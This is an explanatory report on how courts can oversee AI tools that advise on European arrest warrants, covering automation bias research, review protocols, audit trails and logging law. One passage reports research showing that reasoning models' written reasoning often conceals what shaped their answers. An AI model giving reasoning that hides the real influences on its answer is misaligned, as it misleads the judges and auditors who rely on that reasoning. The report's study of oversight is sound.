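The participants were new to the task and used the tool for one session. Court staff have more experience, but they may become complacent over months of use. The team plans a year-long study at the court, which should show whether the gains last.

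### Quotations and explanations

Reviewers can check a quotation, but a fluent explanation may only make the AI's answer more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested written reasoning and highlighting of the relevant text in decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to be wrong too. Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance.

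Highlighting can also save time. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while a one-sentence AI summary made no difference. Students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone.

Changing how a tool presents its advice may only change how often people follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice in various formats, and the advice was right 75% of the time. The format affected how often they followed the advice but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Random overrides would have introduced three errors for each one corrected, so participants were probably only a little better than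 chance at choosing when to disagree.

For a warrant adviser, the screen should therefore open with the legal condition and the relevant passage, in the original language and in translation. The model's explanation can appear only when the reviewer clicks a button. The screen should also give equal space to passages that support the opposite answer. The Default Assistant extracts evidence for a yes-or-no answer, and a reviewer who sees only the passages behind that answer may not look for others.

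### Judging before or after seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may never form an independent view. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers used 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. They simulated the procedure by combining judgments that people had made without AI, then compared the results with judgments by people who had received AI advice. Separate judgments were more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

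The average hides a large difference in how the two methods resolve disagreements.

| When person and AI disagree | Right after AI advice | Right after a tiebreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first opinion, whether or not the AI was right. An independent tiebreaker was much more likely to confirm a correct AI answer, but also more likely to repeat an AI mistake, because the same cases tended to be difficult for both people and AI systems. When the AI was wrong, independent judgments were about 12 points less accurate than judgments made with advice.

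A court shouldn't copy this procedure without changes. If the reader and the tool both miss an earlier judgment, their results match and nobody looks again. If only one of them finds it, a tiebreaker could reject the correct finding. For warrants, any ground that either the reader or the tool identifies should go to the judge to decide on the evidence.

In the invented example of 10,000 warrants, the tool misses 66 of 600 valid grounds. A separate reader who found 80% of those 66 would leave 13 undetected. But the grounds the tool misses are probably hard for people to find too, and a reader who found only half of them would leave 33.

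The same evidence suggests a weakness in asking one person to record a view before seeing the tool's advice. That order should make the reader less likely to miss a ground because the tool missed it, but a reader who has mistakenly recorded "no ground" may keep that view even when the tool correctly flags one. The first reader should therefore not be able to dismiss a flag alone.

### Who should read second, and which files

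In the simulation, the person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so a second person would have been needed as a tiebreaker in about a third of cases on average. Berger and colleagues suggest making the most skilled people tiebreakers, since they are scarce and the role involves fewer cases. Compared with receiving AI advice, the weakest third of decision-makers were 17 points more accurate with a strong tiebreaker and slightly less accurate with a weak one.

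In a court, a staff lawyer could read first and the judge second, since the law requires the judge to make the decision anyway. A court with only one duty judge could ask a colleague at another court to look at disputed points by video, but the duty judge must still be free to disagree.

Courts can also direct effort to the files where the tool is weakest. In the invented example, the tool leaves 8,996 files unflagged. About a fifth of these, 1,774 files, are poorly translated, but they contain 45 of the 66 missed grounds. Suppose a full reading of the poorly translated files finds 80% of the missed grounds in them, and a quicker reading of the rest finds 20%. Together, the two readings find about 40 of the 66, or 60%, and only the 1,774 files need a full reading.

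This calculation uses assumed rates, and Berger and colleagues tested a different method, routing by disagreement. When files are routed by risk, a reviewer who knows that the system has classed a file as low-risk will probably read it less carefully. The court should therefore select some ordinary files at random for a full reading, without telling the reviewer why any file is in the queue.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

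The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The department told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the tool's rules recommend which immigration action officials should consider next. The recommendations concern matters such as immigration bail conditions and deportation. Privacy International, a campaign group that examined training materials for the tool, reported in October 2024 that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

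In support of a complaint by Privacy International, lawyers for people affected said that officials sometimes accepted the tool's recommendations without giving reasons. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists the tool among those the immigration system is trialling or using. The reported rule is specific and comes from the department's training materials, but none of these accounts measures how much it changes decisions.

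If an official must spend five minutes explaining each rejection and would otherwise reject 12 recommendations in a day, accepting them all saves an hour. That gives the official a reason to accept a recommendation when unsure about the case.

An experiment with students provides some evidence for requiring reasons more widely. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided which AI suggestions to use in their writing, and some had to justify their choices in writing. Those students had about 73% lower odds of accepting a flawed suggestion than students who only made a selection. If half the students would otherwise have accepted a flawed suggestion, about 21% would do so when required to justify their choices. Written justification had no clear effect on how often students accepted sound suggestions. The effect on judges may be smaller because they already write reasons routinely.

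Who reads the reviewer's reasons may also matter. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite earlier research in which people who were accountable to others showed less automation bias. Reviewers are likely to put more thought into reasons that a lawyer will challenge at a hearing than into reasons that are only stored in a database.

If the form required the same kind of explanation for every answer, a judge with eleven grounds to consider would soon paste "I agree" into each box. The form should instead ask for details that the reviewer can supply only by opening the file. For example, to accept "no ground" under Article 4(4), the reviewer could enter the date the time limit expires and the number of the page that gives the date of the offence.

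The effort a decision requires of the reviewer should also reflect the harm it could cause. In the Home Office tool, rejecting a recommendation may spare someone an enforcement action, so making rejection harder works against that person. A warrant adviser's flags usually favour the requested person, so requiring a thorough explanation for rejecting one is a useful safeguard, provided the reviewer must also justify a finding that no ground applies.

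### Time and training

The Los Angeles court's four minutes per case seem far too few. The students who audited the cases needed about 14 minutes per case. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six contained defects that should have barred judgment. In the experiment, students without AI caught 8 of 11 such defects when given up to 10 minutes and a checklist, which the court does not normally use. A court could therefore probably improve its review considerably before buying any software.

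The experiment's figures imply that students spent a little over four minutes per case on the seven requirements with the tool and almost six without it. The experiment suggests that a court that currently spends four minutes could use the tool to work more accurately in the same time, but it is no guide to what would happen if the court used the tool to cut the time to three minutes.

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer is a better way to protect review time than requiring a minimum time on a screen, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. When time ran out, the experiment's website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. That is harmless in a study, but a warrant tool should record "not reviewed" and keep the case open.

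In one experiment, all 66 students attended an 80-minute training session with real examples and practice cases, so the results can't show whether training helped. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. Explaining a biased algorithm to participants helped more of them recognise the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average. Giving them feedback on their earlier decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions.

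A course for judges should therefore consist mostly of cases with known answers. A judge could review 20 old warrants with the tool, then see which errors they missed and where the file contained evidence of them. Walter expects feedback to work best when the tool and the task stay the same, so the court should repeat the exercise after a major update.

### Planted errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing with planted errors, although it was designed to test the judgment of AI systems in science. The tester first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy. The tester then introduces one error and compares how the system responds under neutral instructions with how it responds when explicitly asked to look for mistakes.

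Comparing how many errors human reviewers catch under normal conditions with how many they catch when they know an error may be present would help a court learn why they miss errors. Suppose judges catch 8 of 20 planted errors under normal conditions and 17 when warned. They have the necessary knowledge, so the court should look at workload and habits. If they catch only 8 either way, they need better training or clearer evidence on the screen.

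The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that matter. Removing a correct flag tests whether judges search beyond the tool's list, and adding a plausible false flag tests whether they check the ones on it. Closed cases are safest. If the court uses live cases, the system must reveal the error before the judge signs, and the delay must not prolong anyone's detention. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, but the procedure was not designed to test that, and the benefit is unproven for legal review.

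### Authority to disagree

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to provide control. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. This recommendation rests on argument rather than experiment, but most of these conditions are easy to check. For example, an auditor can ask reviewers what happened the last time they disagreed with the tool.

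Judges have strong formal protection, but the staff who prepare their cases may not. A court lawyer whose manager counts completed files per day looks less productive with every extra hour spent on a doubtful flag. McClune (2026) argues in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that systems penalise the person who overrides them, though she offers no data on how often this happens.

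A court can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the tool by leaving agreement rates out of performance reviews and giving reviewers extra time for contested files. It also shouldn't set a target for overrides. If reviewers have to reject 10% of the tool's answers and the tool is right 95% of the time, at least half of those overrides will be mistakes.

### The combined errors of tool and reviewer

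All these choices affect two numbers: how many of the tool's misses reviewers recover, and how many of its correct flags they dismiss. If r is the share of the 66 misses that reviewers recover in the invented example, and d the share of the 534 correct flags that they dismiss, the number of valid grounds lost is

66 × (1 − r) + 534 × d.

| Review | Misses recovered | Correct flags dismissed | Grounds lost |
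| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful review with the tool | 60% | 10% | 80 |
| Weak review with the tool | 20% | 10% | 106 |
| Reviewers often ignore flags | 0% | 30% | 226 |
| Reviewers without the tool find 80% | – | – | 120 |

Even with the weak review, the process loses fewer grounds than it would without the tool. A court that rejected the tool because its judges caught only a fifth of the tool's misses would lose 14 more grounds. But if reviewers often ignore the tool's flags and still rely on it when it flags nothing, the process loses nearly twice as many grounds as it would with no tool.

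Dismissed flags have such a large effect because there are many more correct flags than misses. Dismissing one more correct flag in every hundred loses about five grounds, and reviewers would have to recover an extra 8% of the misses to make up for that. If they dismissed more than 22% of correct flags, the tool would do worse than no tool even if they recovered every miss. Training that only made judges more sceptical could do serious damage in this example, although warnings about automation bias usually focus on people who trust a tool too much.

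Judges would have an understandable reason to dismiss flags, since nearly half are false. If they accepted every flag automatically, they would lose only the 66 grounds that the tool misses, but they would also make 470 wrongful refusals. If careful reviewers rejected nine out of ten false flags, wrongful refusals would fall to 47, but 14 more grounds would be lost. Much of the value of human review here comes from preventing unfounded refusals.

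The comparison also depends on how well the reviewers do without the tool. If they found 90% of grounds unaided, they would miss only 60, and even the careful review in the table would be worse than working without the tool. A court therefore has to measure its unaided performance before it introduces the tool, because afterwards few judges will still work without it.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

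Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, objects to relying on human review at all in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its mistakes. For example, a ministry could answer every criticism of an AI tool that advises on warrants by saying that a judge always decides.

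Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether, and replies that people do sometimes catch errors. He cites De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who found that decision-makers in a real-world setting overruled many erroneous recommendations. Walter would require tests for each high-risk use, comparing the outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed without it. If review failed to prevent harm or made it worse, the law should not rely on it.

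These positions both require evidence before anyone treats the reviewer as a safeguard, so they are closer than Walter suggests. Walter made his proposal while the AI Act was still a draft, and Article 14 as adopted does not set such a test. Most existing evidence is also a poor substitute for one. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical research has concentrated on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real settings.

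A more practical reply to Green is that the current process may be worse. The Los Angeles court already relied on human review, and it granted all six sampled judgments that it should have refused. A tool with mediocre oversight could still protect debtors better than four minutes of unaided human review. But this reply holds only if the court has measured how well both processes work, and it doesn't address Green's prior question of whether the court should use the tool at all. Faster review might help a court process doubtful debt claims in bulk when it should be asking why so few defendants respond.

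Worledge and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that putting a court's practice into software makes it harder to change. They also report that several judges are considering a stricter approach to hearsay evidence, despite the extra work, and hope that the tool will free enough time for such reforms. Whether the tool makes practice harder to change or frees time for reform will depend more on the court's management than on the software.

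Green seems right to put the burden of proof on the court. A court shouldn't cite its judges as a safeguard until it knows how many of the grounds missed by the tool they catch and how many of the tool's correct flags they dismiss. If judges using the tool miss more grounds than judges working without it, the court should fix the process or stop using the tool.

### A protocol for one warrant

Suppose a court in Lisbon receives a Romanian warrant for a man with a two-year sentence for fraud. He has lived in Setúbal for nine years. The warrant gives his old Romanian address and has a ticked box indicating that he received the summons for his trial in person. The protocol below applies even if he consents to surrender, because he may not know that a ground for refusal exists.

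1. A clerk enters the facts, with a page number for each. The clerk copies the Romanian address from the warrant, as many people would.
2. A court lawyer reads the warrant and the rest of the file without seeing the tool's output. For each of the eleven grounds, she records "applies", "does not apply" or "undetermined", with the page she relied on. She finds payslips from Setúbal and records that he meets the residence condition in Article 4(6). She accepts the ticked box and rules out Article 4a, on absence from the trial.
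3. The system locks her answers and runs the tool. The tool finds no Portuguese residence, because of the address. It flags Article 4a and quotes a line from the trial judgment which records that an official left the summons with a neighbour.
4. Software lists both disagreements. The judge receives the two questions and the conflicting passages, without labels showing which answer came from the tool. The judge also checks the pages behind the grounds on which the lawyer and the tool agree.
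5. To dismiss either point, the judge must name the condition that fails and the page that proves it. The payslips settle the question of residence. An interpreter confirms the word "neighbour", so the ticked box is no longer reliable.
6. The court sends Romania one request under Article 15(2). It asks how the man learned of his trial and where he would serve the sentence.
7. At the hearing, both sides address the disputed points. The judge then assesses prison conditions and the right to a fair trial, which the tool has marked "not assessed".
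8. The judge decides whether to use any optional ground that is available and writes the reasons personally. If a point is still marked "not reviewed", the system does not let the judge record "no ground" for it.

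## Recording each decision so that it can be reconstructed

The Lisbon protocol produces two sets of answers, a list of disagreements, and the judge's reasons. If the court keeps only the signed decision, nobody can later tell whether the judge saw the line about the neighbour.

A good audit trail, the stored record of a decision and its basis, passes a simple test. A stranger with no help from the people involved should be able to establish:

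- what facts and documents the tool received
- which versions of the law and the software it applied
- what it reported
- what the reviewer saw and did
- why the judge decided as they did

The person reconstructing a decision might be an appeal judge or an auditor who was not involved in it, working years later, after the clerk has left and the supplier has replaced the language model.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, stress that the record must capture what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. For example, if lawyers are supposed to read the file before they see the tool's answer, time stamps showing when they opened each are much better evidence that they did so than a manual telling them to.

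### A complete record for Seydou's warrant

Suppose Italy receives the warrant for Seydou, the boy who stole spirits a few hours before he turned 14. The court uses a tool like FACILEX, with the printed rule "age below 14" and an added search of the case file. This time, a clerk enters his age as 14 instead of 13. The names, times and version numbers are invented.

| What to store | Entry for Seydou |
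| --- | --- |
| Case | France to Italy, prosecution for theft |
| Source documents | Warrant and Italian translation, received 11 March 2024, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Relevant facts in them | Born 1 January 2010 (page 1); theft on the evening of 31 December 2023 (page 4) |
| Fact entered | Age 14, citing page 1; clerk 07, 12 March, 09:14 |
| Question on the screen | "Age of the requested person", questionnaire version 5 |
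| Legal texts | Framework Decision, Article 3(3); Italian warrant law, Article 18(1)(c), as in force on 31 December 2023 |
| Rule | "Age below 14", version 2, with the approving lawyer's name and the date |
| Software | Rule engine 3.1; language model's dated version, temperature 0, prompt version 3 |
| Passages retrieved | Warrant, page 1 |
| Reviewer's first view | Lawyer 12, 10:02: "Does not apply. Age 14, page 1." |
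| Proof tree | Article 3(3) fails because 14 is not below 14 |
| Output shown | 10:05: "Article 3(3) does not apply. The person is 14." |
| What the judge opened | Summary and page 1, 14:31 to 14:36 |
| Override and reasons | No override: "Aged 14, page 1." |
| Decision | Surrender ordered on 9 April, with the full written reasons |
| What followed | Surrender to France on 16 April |

FACILEX's published output would not be enough to reconstruct a decision. The proof tree that Billi and Parenti print gives Seydou's age without his birth date, the date of the theft or a page number. It also has an empty slot in the entry for the French proceeding. The prose explanation doesn't mention this gap because GPT-4 was prompted to ignore such blanks.

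The tree also lists only the conditions that led to a ground for refusal. If the tool misses a ground, there may be no tree for it. A court therefore needs to store failed attempts to establish a ground as well, with the condition that stopped each one.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose Seydou's French lawyer notices the mistake a year later. An investigator can compare each entry in the record with the one it was based on. The warrant contains the right dates, which make Seydou 13 at the time of the theft. The first wrong value is the clerk's figure of 14. The legal texts are correct, the rule engine applied its rule correctly to the number it received, and the language model repeated the result.

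To check that the clerk's entry changed the outcome, the investigator sets the age to 13, keeps everything else the same and runs the rules again. Article 3(3) now applies. If the outcome had stayed the same, there would have been another error to find.

But the clerk answered accurately, because the question specified no date and Seydou was 14 by the time of the entry. Retraining the clerk would leave the next clerk with the same ambiguous question. The court should correct the question and the rule, then search its records for other people who had a birthday between the offence and the entry.

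The record also helps explain why the review failed. The lawyer took the age from the same page as the clerk, and the judge never opened page 4, which gives the date of the theft. If the record had contained only the output and a signature, the investigator couldn't have distinguished these failures from a misprinted birth date or an outdated rule.

If a fact from one person's case entered another's, it would be harder to trace. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues store each query separately so that two people with the same identifier can't be mixed up.

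### Records from before and after the decision

The question about age was faulty long before Seydou's warrant arrived, so the court also needs records of how people built the tool. Cobbe and colleagues offer a framework for deciding which records to keep. It comes from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine whether a decision-making process was lawful and seldom whether the outcome was right. To examine the process, a court often needs to know which information the decision-maker considered, but not how a model works internally.

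The framework divides automated decision-making into four stages. For a warrant tool, they might produce these records:

- **Commissioning:** the chosen ratio between missed grounds and false flags, the impact assessment and the supplier's contract
- **Model building:** the data or legal sources, the test results, and the options that the team rejected
- **Decision-making:** staff training, the record of each case, and what happened to the person afterwards
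- **Investigation:** audits, their findings, and who received which records

At each stage, the organisation asks who may have to answer for their actions, and to whom. It then keeps information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to that audience. The contract with a supplier matters because the supplier may refuse to hand over records. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which someone was denied information about an automated rent subsidy because the software belonged to a third party.

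They also warn against recording everything. Investigators may be unable to find what matters in a huge log, and even a huge log can lack an important fact because nobody thought to record it. For example, a software team might leave out the wording of a question on a form.

The framework is an argument about good practice that hasn't been tested in a trial, and it doesn't prescribe the exact fields to record. Its focus on process is also an imperfect fit for warrants. If Seydou was 13, Italy had to refuse surrender, however carefully the court followed its procedure. An appeal judge therefore needs the underlying dates as well as the history of the review.

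### Making changes detectable

After a wrongful surrender, the clerk, the court and the supplier might all have a reason to alter the record. Hashes make such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

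h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)).

A simplified version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry's code and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. The chain starts at 0, with "no ground" coded as 0 and "judge accepts" as 1.

| Entry | Original value | Fingerprint | Altered value | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age entered | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Tool's result | 0 | 98 | 0 | 91 |
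| Judge's response | 1 | 87 | 1 | 38 |

Anyone who wrote down the fingerprint 87 on the day can tell that something has changed. This toy version would be easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible fingerprints. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has about 10^77.

Even with a strong chain, an organisation that controls all of it can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The court should therefore send its latest fingerprint each day to an outside body, such as the bar association. Each entry should also include a random number, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry, such as an age, by trying every possibility.

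It also matters who holds the log. *Right to History* (2026) argues that a person should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of what AI agents do on that person's computer, and points out that the AI Act's logging rule assumes a central provider. The court should keep a copy of the log, because a supplier that hosts a warrant tool would hold the evidence of its own mistakes.

A chain can't show that an entry was true when someone made it, so the clerk's 14 would pass every check. It also can't reveal what nobody recorded, such as a phone call from the French prosecutor. When staff find a mistake, they should add a correction and leave the original entry in place.

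### Running the tool again

A rule-based system gives the same result each time it runs with the same inputs and software version. *Euclid-MCP* (2026), which connects language models to Prolog, gives this repeatability as a reason Prolog still matters. But the result can change if a developer lets a rule read today's date from the computer's clock, so any date that affects the result should be a stored input.

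It may not be possible to reproduce the output of a language model that runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier may update or withdraw the model, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the text may then change too.

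In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When he kept the order of the calculations constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. A court that runs its own model could reproduce its answers this way if it kept the model's files and software.

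If the tool uses a hosted model, the court should store the exact text the tool sent to it, including the instructions and retrieved passages, along with the settings, the model's dated version and the complete answer as the reviewer saw it. Running the prompt again may show how stable the answer is, but it can't replace a missing copy of what the judge read.

Decisions are even harder to reconstruct when a tool divides the work between several AI agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then contains the whole decision. It proposes a common way to trace work between agents but leaves the formal specification for later. In the meantime, every component could at least attach the same case number to its log entries.

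### Why a model's reasoning may not explain its answer

An investigator can check GPT-4's description of a FACILEX result against the proof tree. If a language model makes the legal finding itself, there is no proof tree. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not equivalent to a proof tree.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, and a quiz with planted hints differs greatly from a warrant file. Still, a model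 could plausibly adopt the conclusion of a prosecutor's note and then write reasoning that cites only the statute.

The court should store this reasoning as part of the output, not as proof of how the model reached its answer. Changing the input gives better evidence. Suppose an investigator reruns the stored prompt 20 times without the prosecutor's note and gets a different answer in 18 runs. If the answer rarely changes in reruns that include the note, the note probably influenced the original answer, regardless of the stated reasoning.

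The reasons people give have a similar weakness. A judge who writes "aged 14, page 1" may sincerely but wrongly believe that the tool had no influence. The reviewer's first view, locked before the tool's answer appears, at least shows whether they changed their mind afterwards.

### What the law requires

Four provisions set the legal minimum. The AI Act duties cover high-risk systems and will apply to warrant tools from December 2027.

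| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Minimum retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
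| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Criminal justice authorities, through national law | Log who handles personal data, and how | None stated |

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. Reconstructing one person's case is not among these purposes. The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a warrant tool has to decide which fields to log.

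*ComplianceAtlas* (2026) proposes an AI system for finding gaps in compliance. The system checks whether a log records which system was used, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags, and whether the log is linked to the version used. This list would be a reasonable start, but it omits the reviewer's first view and reasons.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs alone don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when a person checks the work, how they correct mistakes and who makes the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot, so this is a proposal rather than a tested standard.

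*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes the more cautious view that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that the effective oversight required by Article 14 was possible. This view fits the wording of the Act better. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. A court therefore can't answer a complaint about poor review just by producing a log.

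### Six months is too short

The six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire before a case is over. Contested warrants in Ireland took an average of about 160 days in 2023. If the court started a log on the day of arrest and deleted it after six months, a person whose case took that long would have only about three weeks after the decision to request the log. An application to the European Court of Human Rights is due within four months of the final national decision, and the ruling can take years. In *Romeo Castaño*, the Court ruled in 2019, three years after Belgium's last refusal.

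But six months is only a minimum. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page has the same words for deployers. For a warrant tool, that should mean keeping the record until proceedings in both states have ended, the person has served any sentence, and the time limits for legal challenges have passed. Both articles let other laws set a different period, so a justice ministry could set one in legislation.

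Both duties also cover only logs the organisation controls. If the supplier hosts everything, the court may have no logs to keep. The contract should require the supplier to give the court a full copy of each record as soon as the judge signs.

Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) requires logs of operations such as collecting, changing, consulting, disclosing and erasing personal data. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the reason, the time and, as far as possible, who was involved. In Seydou's case, such a log could show that the judge consulted his file at 14:31, but not that the tool had reported the wrong result.

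In November 2025 the Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* suggested examining how the traceability rules in the directive and the AI Act fit together. Until there is clear guidance, a court would be sensible to keep the access log separate from the record of the decision. Article 25 of the directive restricts the use of its logs to checking lawfulness, self-monitoring, data security and criminal proceedings, and mixing them with decision records could make it unclear who may use which information.

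### Privacy, judicial independence and secret deliberations

A record detailed enough for a stranger to reconstruct the decision can also contain a child's name, his birth date and an accusation of theft. Data protection law requires authorities to keep no more personal data than they need. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could expose vulnerable people and attract the interest of law enforcement or surveillance programmes.

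The court can reduce the privacy risk by storing page numbers and digital fingerprints (hashes) instead of a second copy of the case file, provided it keeps the original file for as long as it keeps the record. If the hash chain linking the records contains only these fingerprints, the court can later delete the personal details without breaking the chain.

Judges also have reason to worry, because a log of every page they open and every recommendation they reject could help a ministry put pressure on those it thinks refuse too many warrants. Under the AI Act, market surveillance must not affect judicial independence, but a court's own managers could also misuse the data. France went further for published judgments in 2019, when it made it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour.

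Many European countries also keep judges' deliberations secret. If three judges each recorded a first view, the log could reveal who changed their mind. The Lisbon protocol partly avoids this by having a staff lawyer record the first view, and separate access levels can protect the rest.

| Part of the record | Who can read it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs, sources, law, tool's output and final reasons | The deciding judge, the appeal court and, under national procedure, the parties |
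| Staff lawyer's first view, pages opened and times | An auditor who answers to the judiciary, with codes in place of names |
| Judges' drafts, discussions and votes | Nobody, because the tool does not record them |
| Software versions and faults, without personal data | The supplier and the regulator |

Cobbe and colleagues recommend access controls and a record of everyone who consults the data, but do not specify who should see which data. A drawback of the division in the table is that an appeal court would not normally learn that the judge in Seydou's case never opened page 4. The court could still correct the mistake, because the two dates are enough to prove that he was 13. The auditor needs the restricted part to find out why three people missed the mistake.

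## Auditing the tool and its reviewers in use

An investigator can find the ambiguous question about age in the record of Seydou's case, but the record can't show how many other teenagers the question affected, whether the tool misses more grounds in poorly translated files, or whether one court's judges dismiss more correct flags than another's. Measuring these rates takes many cases. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines an audit as a structured assessment of whether past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. An audit can examine a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, so a court can audit its reviewers as well as its software.

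### Seven years with the wrong formula

Dutch probation staff advise prosecutors and courts with the help of OxRec, a risk score that uses thirteen facts, such as age, income and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an audit report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, found that the probation service had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everyone else. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 for general reoffending instead of the published 0.571. Both errors dated from the tool's launch in 2018 and lasted for years while people looked at one case at a time. By 2023–2024, staff were using the tool more than 43,500 times a year.

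Each score looked plausible, since nobody would be surprised by a 34% chance of reoffending that should have been 39%. The screen also didn't show staff how much each fact contributed to the score. Staff's final assessment matched the tool's result in 78% of cases, so a high agreement rate was not evidence that the tool worked.

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate compared the intended calculation with the one in use for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. The comparison included the service's choice to leave out two facts, one of them severe mental illness. The risk category for general reoffending was wrong in 21% of combinations, and in about two-thirds of those it was too low. The category for violent reoffending was wrong in 6% of combinations.

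Some combinations describe many real people and others describe none, so 21% isn't the share of defendants whom the tool misclassified. The service could find that share, and the people affected, by rerunning stored answers from real cases. The inspectorate did not examine how the errors influenced advice or sentences. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that an official told a Dutch news programme she couldn't rule out that the system had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

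A programmer could have caught the swap in 2018 by calculating a few scores by hand from the published formulas. Comparing scores with outcomes would have revealed it much more slowly, because reoffending takes up to two years to observe and even a correctly calculated score often predicts wrongly. An auditor therefore needs the program code as well as the case files.

### Introducing the tool in stages

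A court can find many errors before they harm anyone if it introduces a warrant adviser gradually and sets a condition for each step.

The audit should begin with closed cases that independent lawyers have labelled without seeing the tool's answers. A random set of 300 warrants would contain only about 18 valid grounds at the rate in the invented example, so the court should add more cases with known grounds. The provider shouldn't see the test cases in advance, because it could adjust the tool to fit them.

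The tool can then run silently, processing live warrants while judges work as usual without seeing its answers. This tests the tool on real scans, late documents and hurried data entry, and measures how judges perform without it. But the tool may find an earlier judgment that the judge has overlooked, and the court can't let the surrender go ahead just to protect the experiment. A lawyer outside the case should read every disagreement between the tool and the judge before surrender, and alert the judge to any ground for refusal that looks valid. The alert won't affect the measurement if the system has already stored the judge's first view.

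Judges in a few courts should start using the tool first, with the order of courts drawn by lot. The courts still waiting provide a comparison, so auditors can distinguish the tool's effects from those of a new law or a surge in warrants. If courts volunteered instead, the early ones would probably be keener to use it or less busy than the rest.

After the rollout, the court keeps checking random cases and stops using the tool if errors exceed a limit it set beforehand. Without such a limit, managers can explain away each bad month. For some kinds of error, a single case can be enough to trigger action. For example, if an auditor finds that the rule for a mandatory ground uses the wrong age, the court should suspend that rule the same day.

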